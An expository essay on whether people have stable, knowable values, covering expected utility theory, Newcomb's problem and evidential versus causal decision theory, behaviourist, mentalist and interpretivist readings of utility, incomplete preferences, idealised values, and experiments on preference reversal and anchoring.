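# Whether people have stable values, and what knowing them means when a choice has been predicted

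## What decision theory assumes about values, and the problem of being predicted

Decision theory studies how a person, or anything else that can deliberate and act, should choose given what they believe and want. Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and Leonard Savage gave it much of its present form between the 1920s and the 1950s. Its central rule is that when the results of a choice are uncertain, the chooser should prefer the option with the greatest expected value, judged by whatever they find valuable. The rule does not restrict what people may value, but it assumes that their values are definite enough to judge a choice by.

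Whether people meet that assumption is partly a question for psychology. It becomes pressing for philosophers when someone has predicted a person's choice. In the standard example, Newcomb's problem, a predictor sets a person's reward based on a forecast of what she will do. Philosophers have argued about the problem in print since 1969, and much of the argument depends on how much the person knows about herself.

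### Preferences and utility

Suppose a teacher has two job offers, one from a city school that pays well and one from a school that pays less in the village where her parents live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses "preference" to mean a comparative attitude, so she has a preference if she ranks the city job above the village job, below it or equal to it. Her values, by contrast, are the lasting concerns, such as money or closeness to family, that this preference and many others are supposed to express.

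Decision theorists ask that a person's preferences be complete and transitive. Completeness means that she can compare every pair of options. She may rank two jobs equally, but she must have a view about how they compare. Transitivity means, for example, that if she likes a job abroad at least as much as a city job, and the city job at least as much as a village job, then she must like the job abroad at least as much as the village job.

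The usual defence of transitivity is that a person who breaks it can lose money without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* has the case of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. A dealer trades her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She now holds the stamp she began with and is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can start again. (The argument does need her to go on paying, which a critic may doubt that she would.)

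Independence is the rule that whatever two gambles have in common should not affect how a person ranks them. If both job offers had the same one-in-ten chance of falling through and leaving the teacher in her present post, that risk should not change which offer she prefers. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a well-known way in which people break this rule. In one version, they choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the sure sum. Removing a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 against a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people then choose the larger prize. The part the options shared has affected their ranking, and plenty of people see nothing irrational in that.

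In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern combined these conditions with a fourth, continuity, which requires that if one outcome ranks between two others, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as getting the middle one for certain. They proved that a person's preferences over gambles satisfy all four conditions if and only if a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, represents them. This means that she ranks gambles as if she were comparing their expected utilities. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' numbers, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

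The teacher's three jobs illustrate how utilities are assigned. The village job, her least favourite, gets a utility of 0, and the job abroad, her favourite, gets 1. If she finds the city job exactly as good as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of the job abroad and a 1/4 chance of the village job, the city job has a utility of 0.75. The end points are arbitrary. If they were 1 and 5, the city job would have a utility of 4 and her choices would be the same. The numbers don't measure how much she cares about her work compared with anyone else. What, if anything, a utility function describes inside a real person is a separate question.

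### Having values, keeping them and knowing them

Suppose the teacher cannot say which job she prefers. She may have a ranking that reflection would reveal. Or she may have no ranking, and reflection could lead her to prefer either job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes these cases in its account of incomplete preferences and adds a harder one, in which no amount of thought will help because the person cannot weigh the considerations against each other. Its example is a choice between the death of two acquaintances and the death of one friend.

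So whether a person has definite values, whether she knows them, and whether they last are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible. The teacher might hold firm views each year and report them correctly, even though they change from year to year. Or she might have cared most about her family all her life while sincerely believing that she cared most about her career.

Much of the evidence on whether people have stable values is hard to interpret because the same choices can have several explanations. If someone picks the city job in March and the village job in June, her values may have changed. But she may equally have had no preference on either date and made one up when asked, or had the same preference throughout and misreported it once.

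The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern bears only on the first question, and only conditionally. If her preferences at a given time obey the conditions, a utility function represents them. The theorem does not show whether her preferences will be the same next year, or whether she could state her own ranking. Completeness is also the condition that philosophers most readily give up. For economists who identify preference with choice, it holds automatically, since a person who must choose will choose something. Most philosophers take preference to be a judgement that explains choice, so they allow that a person can take a job without having judged it the better one. Many of them hold that rationality constrains the judgements a person makes but does not require her to make one about every pair of options. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a weaker condition, which most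 decision theorists accept, that a person may leave some pairs unranked provided that she could rank them all without contradicting herself.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised this puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A person faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted she would take both. She knows all this, wants only money, and cannot now change what the boxes hold.

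| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. Yet people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. These two arguments correspond to causal and evidential decision theory, which Huttegger (2023) compares in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Here A is an act, S₁ and S₂ are the two possible states of the opaque box, P gives the chooser's probabilities, and u gives the utility of an outcome.

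Evidential decision theory weighs each outcome by its probability *given that she performs the act*:

V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × u(A, S₂)

Causal decision theory uses the plain probabilities of the states, because her act has no influence on them:

U(A) = P(S₁) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂) × u(A, S₂)

The second formula works only if the states are beyond her influence. A student deciding whether to study for an exam cannot treat "I will pass" as such a state, since studying makes passing more likely. The philosopher David Lewis dealt with this by defining the states as complete hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend on what she does. For the student, one hypothesis might be that she will pass only if she studies. The two theories then usually agree, because acts that are evidence of a good result usually also cause it.

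In Newcomb's problem they disagree. Let the predictor be right 90% of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and let utility go up in proportion to money. The evidential values are:

V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

For the causal calculation, let q be her probability that the million is in the box, whatever that probability may be:

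U(one box) = q × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of q, so a causal decision theorist doesn't need to know how accurate the predictor is.

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, presents a vivid argument that two-boxers use. In it, a friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice pays more. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the chooser can take both without waiting for the signal. An evidential decision theorist, oddly, would prefer not to know what is in the box. Once she sees inside, she too will take both, and a person who takes both can expect only $101,000, so before looking she should be willing to pay $100,000 to keep the box shut.

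One-boxers argue that if two-boxing were rational, two-boxers would not end up so much poorer. Two-boxers reply that the two groups faced different options. Someone in front of a full box was choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and deserves no credit for taking the smaller sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* also makes a partial concession. A causal decision theorist can agree that someone who expects to meet the predictor would do well to become a one-boxer first, because a change of character would influence the prediction if it came before the boxes were filled or left empty.

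Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* from 2020, 39% of the 1,071 philosophers who took a position on it accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one, and 31% gave some other answer.

### How good the predictor has to be

The conflict does not depend on an uncanny predictor. Let r be the sure prize, R the hidden one and a the predictor's accuracy, the same for both kinds of chooser. One-boxing has an evidential value of aR. A two-boxer always gets r, and gets R as well when the predictor is wrong, so two-boxing has a value of r + (1 − a)R. One-boxing is ahead when

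aR > r + (1 − a)R

Moving the terms in R to the left gives 2aR > R + r, and hence

a > 1/2 + r/(2R)

With $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 50.05%, barely better than a coin toss. If the hidden prize were only $10,000, the predictor would need to be right more than 55% of the time.

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) reaches the same threshold without assuming that the predictor is equally accurate for both choices. One-boxing has the higher evidential value when the threshold is exceeded by the average of two probabilities, that the prediction is right given that she takes one box and that it is right given that she takes both. This can happen even if the predictor is much better at forecasting one choice than the other. If it correctly forecasts 95% of two-boxers but only 10% of one-boxers, the average is 52.5%, and one-boxing is worth $100,000 in evidential terms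 against $51,000 for two-boxing. The appendix to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives a general form of the point, that for any predictor that does better than blind guessing, some hidden prize is large enough to make one-boxing the evidential choice. Lewis, himself a two-boxer, concluded that the predictor could be an ordinary person in the same predicament, whose decision is a weak guide to one's own.

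People's intuitions do not follow the arithmetic closely. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, disagrees and thinks many would still take one. Neal favours two boxes against any predictor of this ordinary kind. He thinks high accuracy serves instead to make it harder for a person to believe she is an exception. If she is told that a predictor is right about 90% of people, she may suspect that she belongs to the other 10%, but she would find it much harder to believe that she belongs to an exceptional 0.01%.

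### What the predictor knows and what the chooser knows

That suspicion bears on the calculation's use of 90%, which is the predictor's success rate with other people. An evidential decision theorist needs the probability that the prediction is right about *her*, given her act and everything she already knows about herself. Neal explicitly requires the two figures to agree in Newcomb's problem. Under this condition, nothing else the chooser knows, such as the city she lives in or how much she hated her decision theory course, should change how likely she thinks a correct prediction is, given her choice.

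The condition can easily fail. In a story that Viger, Hefer and Viger published in 2019, an oracle named Cassandra interviews game show contestants and predicts their choices with 99% accuracy. She asks one contestant only about being a graduate student in philosophy. The student takes both boxes, and the opaque one is empty. The story makes fun of two-boxers, but Neal argues that this contestant never faced Newcomb's problem. She knew that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes and that Cassandra had only that fact to base her prediction on. She could therefore work out before deciding that the opaque box was empty, and in that case both theories favour taking the $1,000.

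Now suppose the student has only just started her degree and has no idea what her fellow students think. Cassandra uses the same method and the box is still empty, so the only difference from the previous case is what the student knows. Her own choice is now her best evidence of what philosophy students do, and therefore of what Cassandra predicted, so the two theories again lead to different choices.

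A person can easily know whether she studies philosophy, but a predictor might use facts that are harder for her to know, such as how much she really wants the money or how she tends to reason under pressure. Defenders of the "tickle" argument hold that a rational chooser can learn enough about her own beliefs and desires that her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, is much less confident that people can know themselves this well. He thinks humans are clearly largely ignorant of how they make decisions, and compares them with large institutions that hire outside auditors to find out how their own decisions are made. The teacher's case also raised the possibility that a person has no preference until she chooses. There is then no preference for her or the predictor to discover in advance, so the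 predictor has to use something else, such as her past choices or the choices of people like her.

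## What it would take for a person to have a utility function

A predictor can forecast the teacher's choice from her values only if she has some. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives each of her possible jobs a number, but only if her preferences are consistent, and it leaves open what the numbers describe. Behaviourists think they summarise her choices, mentalists think they measure the desires that cause her choices, and interpretivists think they are part of whichever account makes the most sense of her conduct as a whole.

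### Why the theorem does not settle the matter

In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) point out that representing a bank machine as a tireless human teller does not make it one. Likewise, a person's preferences can fit the expected utility formula even if the person did not form them by weighing utilities.

Meacham and Weisberg's fuller example is Sherlock Holmes, who starts out maximising expected utility. A blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences as they were. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows how to put her there, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same utilities as before the blow, because it works from preferences alone. One might object that no one's desires and preferences could differ so completely. Meacham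 and Weisberg reply that this is a further claim about psychology, which the theorem does not provide.

The choice of scale raises a similar problem. If we replace each of the teacher's utilities u for the three jobs with its square, v = u², the village job stays at 0 and the job abroad at 1, but the city job falls from 0.75 to 0.5625. If she ranks gambles by the average of √v instead of the average of u, all her preferences stay the same, because √v is u. So we cannot tell from her preferences whether her desire for the city job is three-quarters of the way from her desire for the village job to her desire for the job abroad, or only a little over half. In 2000, the philosopher Lyle Zynda made a related point about degrees of belief, which *Realism and representations in decision theory* discusses.

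Real people also break the theorem's conditions. Meacham and Weisberg observe that many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although the trip saves $10 either way. If every impulse and bias counts as part of a person's utility, nobody can fail to maximise it. Even these shoppers would maximise theirs, because they would count as enjoying a bargain on groceries enough to justify the drive.

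Defenders can reply that people come close to meeting the conditions, so the numbers are roughly right. Meacham and Weisberg answer that rival theories come closer, such as prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky designed to fit people's actual choices between gambles. Defenders can also say that the numbers would describe a person's desires if her preferences did meet the conditions. But psychologists have never studied such a person, and she might have become consistent by some method other than maximising expected utility. Defenders can instead define "utility" as whatever the theorem assigns. Most people then have no utilities, and the few who have them maximise them by definition, so advising them to do so is pointless.

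### Utility as a summary of choices

For a behaviourist, the teacher prefers the city job to the village job if she chooses it, or would choose it, when offered both. Her utility function summarises many such facts. This view is still common among economists, and Thoma (2021) defends it well in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. People choose out of habit, impulse or duty, and sometimes after long thought. A theory without assumptions about their mental processes can cover all these cases as long as their choices are consistent. Researchers have also applied it fruitfully to rats and pigeons. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2016) prefers the mentalist reading for describing how people choose but thinks the behaviourist one is indispensable for prescribing how they should choose.

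The main difficulty is that choices alone do not show the reasons behind them. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, illustrate this with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who would take the biggest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and politely takes the medium one. When only the medium and small apples are left, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, because he picks medium over small the first time and small over medium the second.

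A behaviourist can restore consistency by redescribing the options, so that "the biggest apple left" is a different option from "a medium apple when there is a larger one". But the guest might be following a rule of manners or trying to win his host's approval, and his choices fit either explanation. Thoma accepts that the theorist must describe options in a way that fits the chooser's beliefs about them. She considers this a small concession because it attributes beliefs to the guest but no desires.

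On the behaviourist reading, we also can't explain people's choices by their preferences, as we ordinarily do. If the teacher's preference for the city job is just her tendency to choose it, she cannot have chosen it *because* she preferred it. This matters to the teacher, who is trying to decide and cannot look up what she would choose, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to forecast her choice.

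### Utility as a measure of desire

Mentalists hold that preferences are real states of mind that help to cause choices. Dietrich and List defend this by comparing preferences with electrons. Scientists normally believe in the unobservable things their best theories require, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. The best theories of economic choice require preferences and beliefs, so economists should believe in these too. On this account, a state of mind is a preference largely because of its role in moving a person to act. So there is a fact about why the guest took the medium apple, and one could investigate it by asking him or by observing him in other situations.

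This argument supports preferences better than it supports utility functions. Dietrich and List see no reason why a good theory of behaviour must describe people as maximising a single quantity. If the best theory consisted of rules of thumb, their principle would support believing in those rules.

Thoma objects that few people have preferences as detailed as decision theory requires. A desire for coffee explains why someone picks up a mug, but the theory needs her preferences about much more specific outcomes, such as drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when she is not running late, with enough left for her flatmate. The teacher may care about money and about her parents without having any attitude to a salary of $61,300 at a distance of ninety miles. Thoma concludes that a detailed ranking is best treated as a summary of choices, from which one can infer the broader desires that explain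 them.

*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, a 2020 reply to Dietrich and List, raises a different objection to mentalism. It argues that if a preference is whatever plays a certain role between what a person perceives and what she does, then claims about her preferences reduce to claims about how she is disposed to respond. This kind of mentalism would then differ little from behaviourism.

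### Utility as the best reading of a person

Lewis and the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a person, including how she would behave in any situation, and has to work out what she believes, wants and means. The interpreter looks for the account that makes the person most reasonable overall. On this view, having a desire means that the best such account includes it, so we don't need to find a utility of 0.75 recorded in her head.

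This approach is appealing partly because it explains why having preferences seems to require some consistency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson compared "prefers" to "is longer than". If measurements suggested that one stick was longer than a second, the second longer than a third and the third longer than the first, we would suspect the measurements. Similarly, an interpreter who meets the stamp collector with circular preferences should look for another way of understanding her. The approach judges the account as a whole, so it can tolerate lapses in consistency.

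Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, object that existing theorems do not meet the interpreter's needs. Lewis and Davidson relied on Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which makes fairly modest demands on preferences. In that theory, preferences fix only the product of how probable a person thinks something is and how much she wants it. If news that makes no difference has a utility of 0, a 30% belief in something worth 10 gives the same product as a 60% belief in something worth 5. The interpreter may be unable to tell these apart, or even to tell which of two events she thinks more likely.

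Leonard Savage's theory separates belief from desire but requires much more of a person's preferences. For example, she must have preferences about acts that would have the same result in every possible circumstance, whether a meteorite wipes out humanity or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. It is hard to see how anyone could be offered such an act, or why a sensible person would have a view about it. Other versions avoid this problem by taking some of her beliefs as given, but the interpreter was supposed to discover those beliefs.

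The objection is aimed at the ambitious project of deriving facts about minds from physical facts alone. It is less of a problem for everyday interpretation of a friend, whose language we already understand and whom we can ask what she expects. Lewis also allowed that some gaps in the interpretation might be gaps in the person, and gave the example of a compulsive thief with confused desires. If the teacher is confused in that way, the best account of her will not contain a single utility function.

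### Values that exist only once someone asks

The three readings disagree about what a utility function describes. Psychologists have also questioned whether people have any preferences to describe before someone asks about them. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* opens with a joke about three baseball umpires that Tversky and Richard Thaler had used in 1990. The first umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them.

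The umpire who calls pitches as he sees them is like a person whose values exist as her body temperature does. She reports them as well as she can but may get them wrong. The umpire who calls pitches as they are is like someone who knows her values directly, as she knows her multiplication tables. The last umpire is like someone who forms a preference while answering. Slovic thinks the evidence best fits this last account, at least for important, complex or unfamiliar choices, because equivalent ways of asking about the same options often produce different rankings.

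This affects what it means to ask people about their values. Economists sometimes ask what people would pay to protect a wetland and treat the answer as a measurement. In 1993, Slovic and two colleagues proposed that the designers of such surveys should see themselves as architects helping people build a defensible value, rather than archaeologists uncovering one that already exists.

The statistician Glenn Shafer had drawn a similar conclusion about decision theory. In *Savage Revisited* (1986), he argued that people construct their probabilities and preferences as they analyse a decision, along with the simplified "small world" of possibilities in which they analyse it. On this view, a person who works out an expected utility is arguing by analogy, comparing her problem with that of a gambler who faces known odds and prizes. The analogy might suit someone deciding whether to insure a bicycle,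 but it is weaker for the teacher, who cannot be sure how much living near her parents will matter to her until she has tried it. Shafer thought other arguments are sometimes more convincing. His own theory of decision, reviewed in Denœux's *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2019), replaces utilities with goals.

People can construct preferences from reasons and values they already have, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes. The teacher may have cared about money and family for years and still have no ranking of these two jobs until she has to choose. Some preferences hardly need constructing. Newcomb's problem stipulates that the chooser wants only money, so she does not have to think about whether $1,001,000 is better than $1,000,000, but she may have to work out on the spot which act to prefer.

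### When neither option is better

If the teacher cannot rank the city job and the village job, she might find them equally good. Joseph Raz, Ruth Chang and others have developed the "small-improvement" argument to rule this out. If the city job paid $500 a year more, she would clearly prefer it to the original city job. If the two original jobs were equally good to her, the better-paid city job would have to be better than the village job. But she may judge that it is not. In that case the original jobs were not equally good to her, and since neither was better, she had no ranking of them in the usual sense.

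The argument works only if she judges that the improved job is *not* better, and failing to notice that it is better doesn't amount to that judgment. She might have an exact ranking that she cannot detect, and $500 may or may not be enough to change the order. John Broome has proposed instead that "better than" is vague here, as "bald" is vague for a man with thinning hair.

Chang thinks that the jobs may be comparable through a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. She argues for it by comparing Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative than a talentless sculptor, so the two are comparable. A series of slightly better sculptors could lead from that sculptor to Michelangelo. If a small improvement can never make a comparable pair incomparable, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Yet a small-improvement argument suggests that neither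 is better and that they are not equal. Critics answer that this reasoning resembles the paradox in which removing one grain never destroys a heap, and that many harmless steps might still add up to a change from comparable to incomparable.

Economists and philosophers can represent such cases with a set of utility functions in place of one. Robert Aumann studied expected utility without completeness in 1962, and in 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a theorem that parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's. If a person's preferences over gambles meet suitable versions of the other conditions, there is a set 𝒰 of utility functions such that

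A is at least as good as B if and only if EU(A) ≥ EU(B) for every u in 𝒰

where EU is the expected utility calculated with u. When the functions disagree about which option is better, she has no ranking. The teacher's set might contain one function that gives more weight to money and one that gives more weight to family:

| | More weight on money | More weight on family |
|---|---|---|
| City job | 8 | 3 |
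| City job plus $500 | 9 | 4 |
| Village job | 5 | 7 |

Only entries in the same column can be compared. The raise improves the city job in both columns, so she prefers the city job with the raise to the one without it. The village job is worse than both city jobs in the first column and better than both in the second, so she cannot rank it against either. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. A raise large enough to pay for frequent visits home might make the city job better than the village job in both columns, and she would then prefer it.

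Tan and colleagues likewise suggest that researchers who model human preferences use several numbers, or a range of them, where a single utility would hide such conflicts. The theory then no longer always determines a choice. Denœux distinguishes an option that is at least as good as every other from one to which no other is preferred. None of the teacher's options is at least as good as every other, but no option is preferred to the village job or to the city job with the raise, so the theory permits either. A predictor who knew her whole set of utility functions could rule out the original city job but could not say which of the others she would take.

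She can also lose out through a series of permissible choices. She might exchange the improved city job for the village job, since she prefers neither, and then exchange the village job for the original city job for the same reason. She would then have given up $500 a year for nothing. She can avoid this by remembering what she has turned down and refusing anything worse, but then her choice depends on her past as well as her current options. Chang suggests that a person can commit herself to one of two options that are on a par and so give herself a reason to prefer it.

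### What a person would want if she knew more

Perhaps the teacher is confused now, and her real values are what she would want after thinking it through. This would help when her words and choices conflict, but it may be circular. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Decision Theory and Rationality* describes an argument by José Luis Bermúdez that a person whose choice contradicts her stated preference has to decide which of the two to endorse. To make this new decision, she already needs a considered preference about which one to endorse.

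Full-information theories are meant to stop this regress with a fact about what she *would* want. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of him would want his actual self to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. His informed self would want him to want clear fluids. In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), Lewis proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that a thing is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible.

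These theories explain how people can be wrong about what is good for them. Lonnie's case is persuasive because almost any way of informing him would change his mind in the same direction, but the teacher's choice might depend on how she is informed. J. David Velleman, criticising a similar theory of Richard Brandt's in 1988, argued that the same facts can move a person differently depending on how she represents them. A table of salaries and travel times might draw the teacher to the city, and a film of her parents eating dinner alone might draw her home. Both could be accurate, and no way of presenting the facts is uniquely complete.

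Knowing what a life is like may also require living it. In 1994 David Sobel considered whether an idealised person could try every possible life in turn. The order would affect her, since she would bring memories of earlier lives to later ones. Those memories would prevent her from properly experiencing some lives, such as that of an Amish person who does not know what the outside world offers. She could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it is far from clear that anyone could absorb so many at once and stay sane, or that she would react to them in only one way.

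Connie Rosati raised a related worry in 1995. To appreciate very different lives from the inside, a person would need traits and outlooks that do not fit together in one character. Even if such a person were possible, she might be so unlike the teacher that the teacher would have no reason to defer to her. In Sobel's version, the idealised self sees a return to ordinary life as we might see severe brain damage, and would prefer her actual self to die. Railton's theory partly answers this worry, because it depends on what the informed self would want if she were to be in the actual person's position. That gives her a stake in the actual person's life, but it does not guarantee that she still shares the person's concerns.

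Joe Carlsmith's essay "On the limits of idealized values" (2021) applies both worries to the hope that idealisation will reveal a person's values. Many idealised versions of her are possible, they may disagree, and nothing about the procedure shows which one she should trust. Carlsmith concludes that her present self has to make some of that choice. She can still learn from imagining better-informed versions of herself, much as she might from advisers.

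A defender of idealisation could count only the preferences that a person would form on every reasonable route to full information. This keeps the verdict that Lonnie should avoid milk. But if the teacher would prefer the city job on some routes and the village job on others, she is left with several utility functions and no ranking of the two jobs, which is the incompleteness that idealisation was supposed to remove. A predictor has a simpler reason not to rely on idealised preferences. He must forecast what people will do with the information they actually have, so he should still bet that Lonnie will order milk.

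## How stable people's preferences are across questions and over time

A preference that exists before anyone asks about it should stay the same when the question changes. If the teacher prefers the city job to the village job, she should rank the city job higher whether a friend asks which she would take or how much each is worth to her. She should also give the same ranking next month, unless she or the jobs have changed. Psychologists have found that asking in a different way can reverse a person's ranking within an hour. But people's ranking of their broadest concerns changes much more slowly, and most of it lasts a decade or more.

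### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran an experiment on the floor of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. Players bet with chips worth 25 cents each. One pair of bets was:

| | If she wins | If she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11/12 chance of gaining 12 chips | 1/12 chance of losing 24 chips |
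| Long shot | 2/12 chance of gaining 79 chips | 10/12 chance of losing 5 chips |

On average the two bets are worth the same:

Safe bet: 11/12 × 12 − 1/12 × 24 = 9 chips

Long shot: 2/12 × 79 − 10/12 × 5 = 9 chips

A sensible person could therefore prefer either. Each player chose one of the two bets and later named the lowest price at which she would sell each. Slovic reports that players chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% put a higher price on the long shot. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher. Psychologists call this preference reversal.

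The casino study followed three laboratory experiments with a total of 261 male undergraduates, reported in Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971). In the largest experiment, 73% of the students priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, was rare, and 83% of the students never made it. Carelessness alone would not obviously make one reversal so much more common than the other.

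Reversals can also cost people money. Suppose a player prices the long shot at $4 and the safe bet at $2, yet prefers the safe bet. If those prices are what the bets are worth to her, she will buy the long shot for $3.90, swap it for the safe bet and sell that for $2.10. She has then lost $1.80 without playing either bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that they could take money this way from people who stuck to their answers, as some did.

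The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the experiments were at fault. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they say openly that they designed their own to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They drew up thirteen objections, one of which was that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. So economists ran the new sessions, let people say that they were indifferent, and varied whether real money was at stake. When students chose the safe bet, they still priced the long shot higher 56% of the time without real stakes and 70% of the time with them. The opposite reversal occurred 11% and 13% of the time. (Random slips can move these percentages too, so the rise is weak evidence that money makes people less consistent.)

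Reversals disappeared in some later experiments, where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and faced large losses for inconsistency. But Collins and James (2015) point out that in one of these experiments, a market replaced the usual pricing task. In the usual task, a person working alone names her lowest selling price, then sells if a randomly drawn offer is at least that high. In a market, she also sees what other people will pay, so she may be learning about them as well as about her own tastes.

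In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman worked out what causes the inconsistency. People's preferences might run in a circle, like the stamp collector's, or their prices might not reflect the preferences that guide their choices. To separate these explanations, the three psychologists also asked people to choose between each bet and a sum of cash that fell between the prices they had set for the two bets. Someone who prices the long shot at $4 should prefer it to $3 in cash, so if she takes the cash, she has overpriced the bet. Only 10% of the reversals involved circular preferences, while overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds.

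Slovic's explanation is that a person who has to answer in dollars starts from the dollars she could win and adjusts too little for the odds. When he and two colleagues replaced the cash prizes with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The same explanation predicts reversals even without risk. When offered $1,600 in eighteen months or $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

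People's choices also conflict with their judgments that two options are equally good. In 1975 Slovic gave people pairs of options, such as two baseball players with different batting averages and home runs, and asked them to adjust one option until the two were equally good. When they later had to choose between the two, they tended to take the one that was better on the measure they thought more important. The teacher might say that $70,000 would make the city job exactly as good as the village job, but still turn it down at that salary because she thinks family matters more than money. It isn't obvious that either answer shows her real preference.

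### Sensible prices from an arbitrary start

In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec argued that a person can answer a series of questions consistently even though the first answer was close to arbitrary. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 among those in the bottom fifth. Nearly all the students still offered more for the better of two wines.

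The three economists called this "coherent arbitrariness". In another experiment, they paid people to listen to an unpleasant noise. They first asked some people whether they would do it for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. The 50-cent group then asked for about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group for about 40 cents. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer, so an economist who saw only how their prices varied with duration might conclude that they had firm preferences about noise.

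Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. Oscar Bergman and colleagues found the social security effect again in Sweden in 2010, using the country's equivalent numbers. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis tested common goods and lotteries and found little anchoring, which is the pull of an irrelevant number on a later judgement. Maniadis and two other colleagues repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. In 2020, Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof reported that a plainly random price for a bottle of wine had no anchoring effect in a large sample.

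Anchoring is well established for factual estimates, such as the distance between two cities. There is more doubt about how far a number that people know is meaningless can shift what they will pay. A starting price that looks like a hint about quality may have more influence, but a person who follows it could be learning about quality from it. The original keyboard effect is probably a poor guide to how arbitrary most valuations are.

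### Whether experience reveals preferences or creates them

The American marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that research on constructed preferences had gone too far. A shopper who knows nothing about pillows may pick the medium-firm one because it is in the middle of the range. If the shop adds a softer one, the middle shifts, and her choice may shift too. But whether she likes the pillow after sleeping on it for a week has little to do with how the shop presented it. Simonson called this disposition to like or dislike something an inherent preference. It can exist before she tries the product, and it limits which constructed choices she will keep making.

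Plott had made a similar proposal for economics in 1996, the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people facing an unfamiliar task respond impulsively and are swayed by irrelevant features, but that with practice, feedback and something at stake, their choices come to reflect preferences they already had. The markets in which reversals disappeared fit this hypothesis well.

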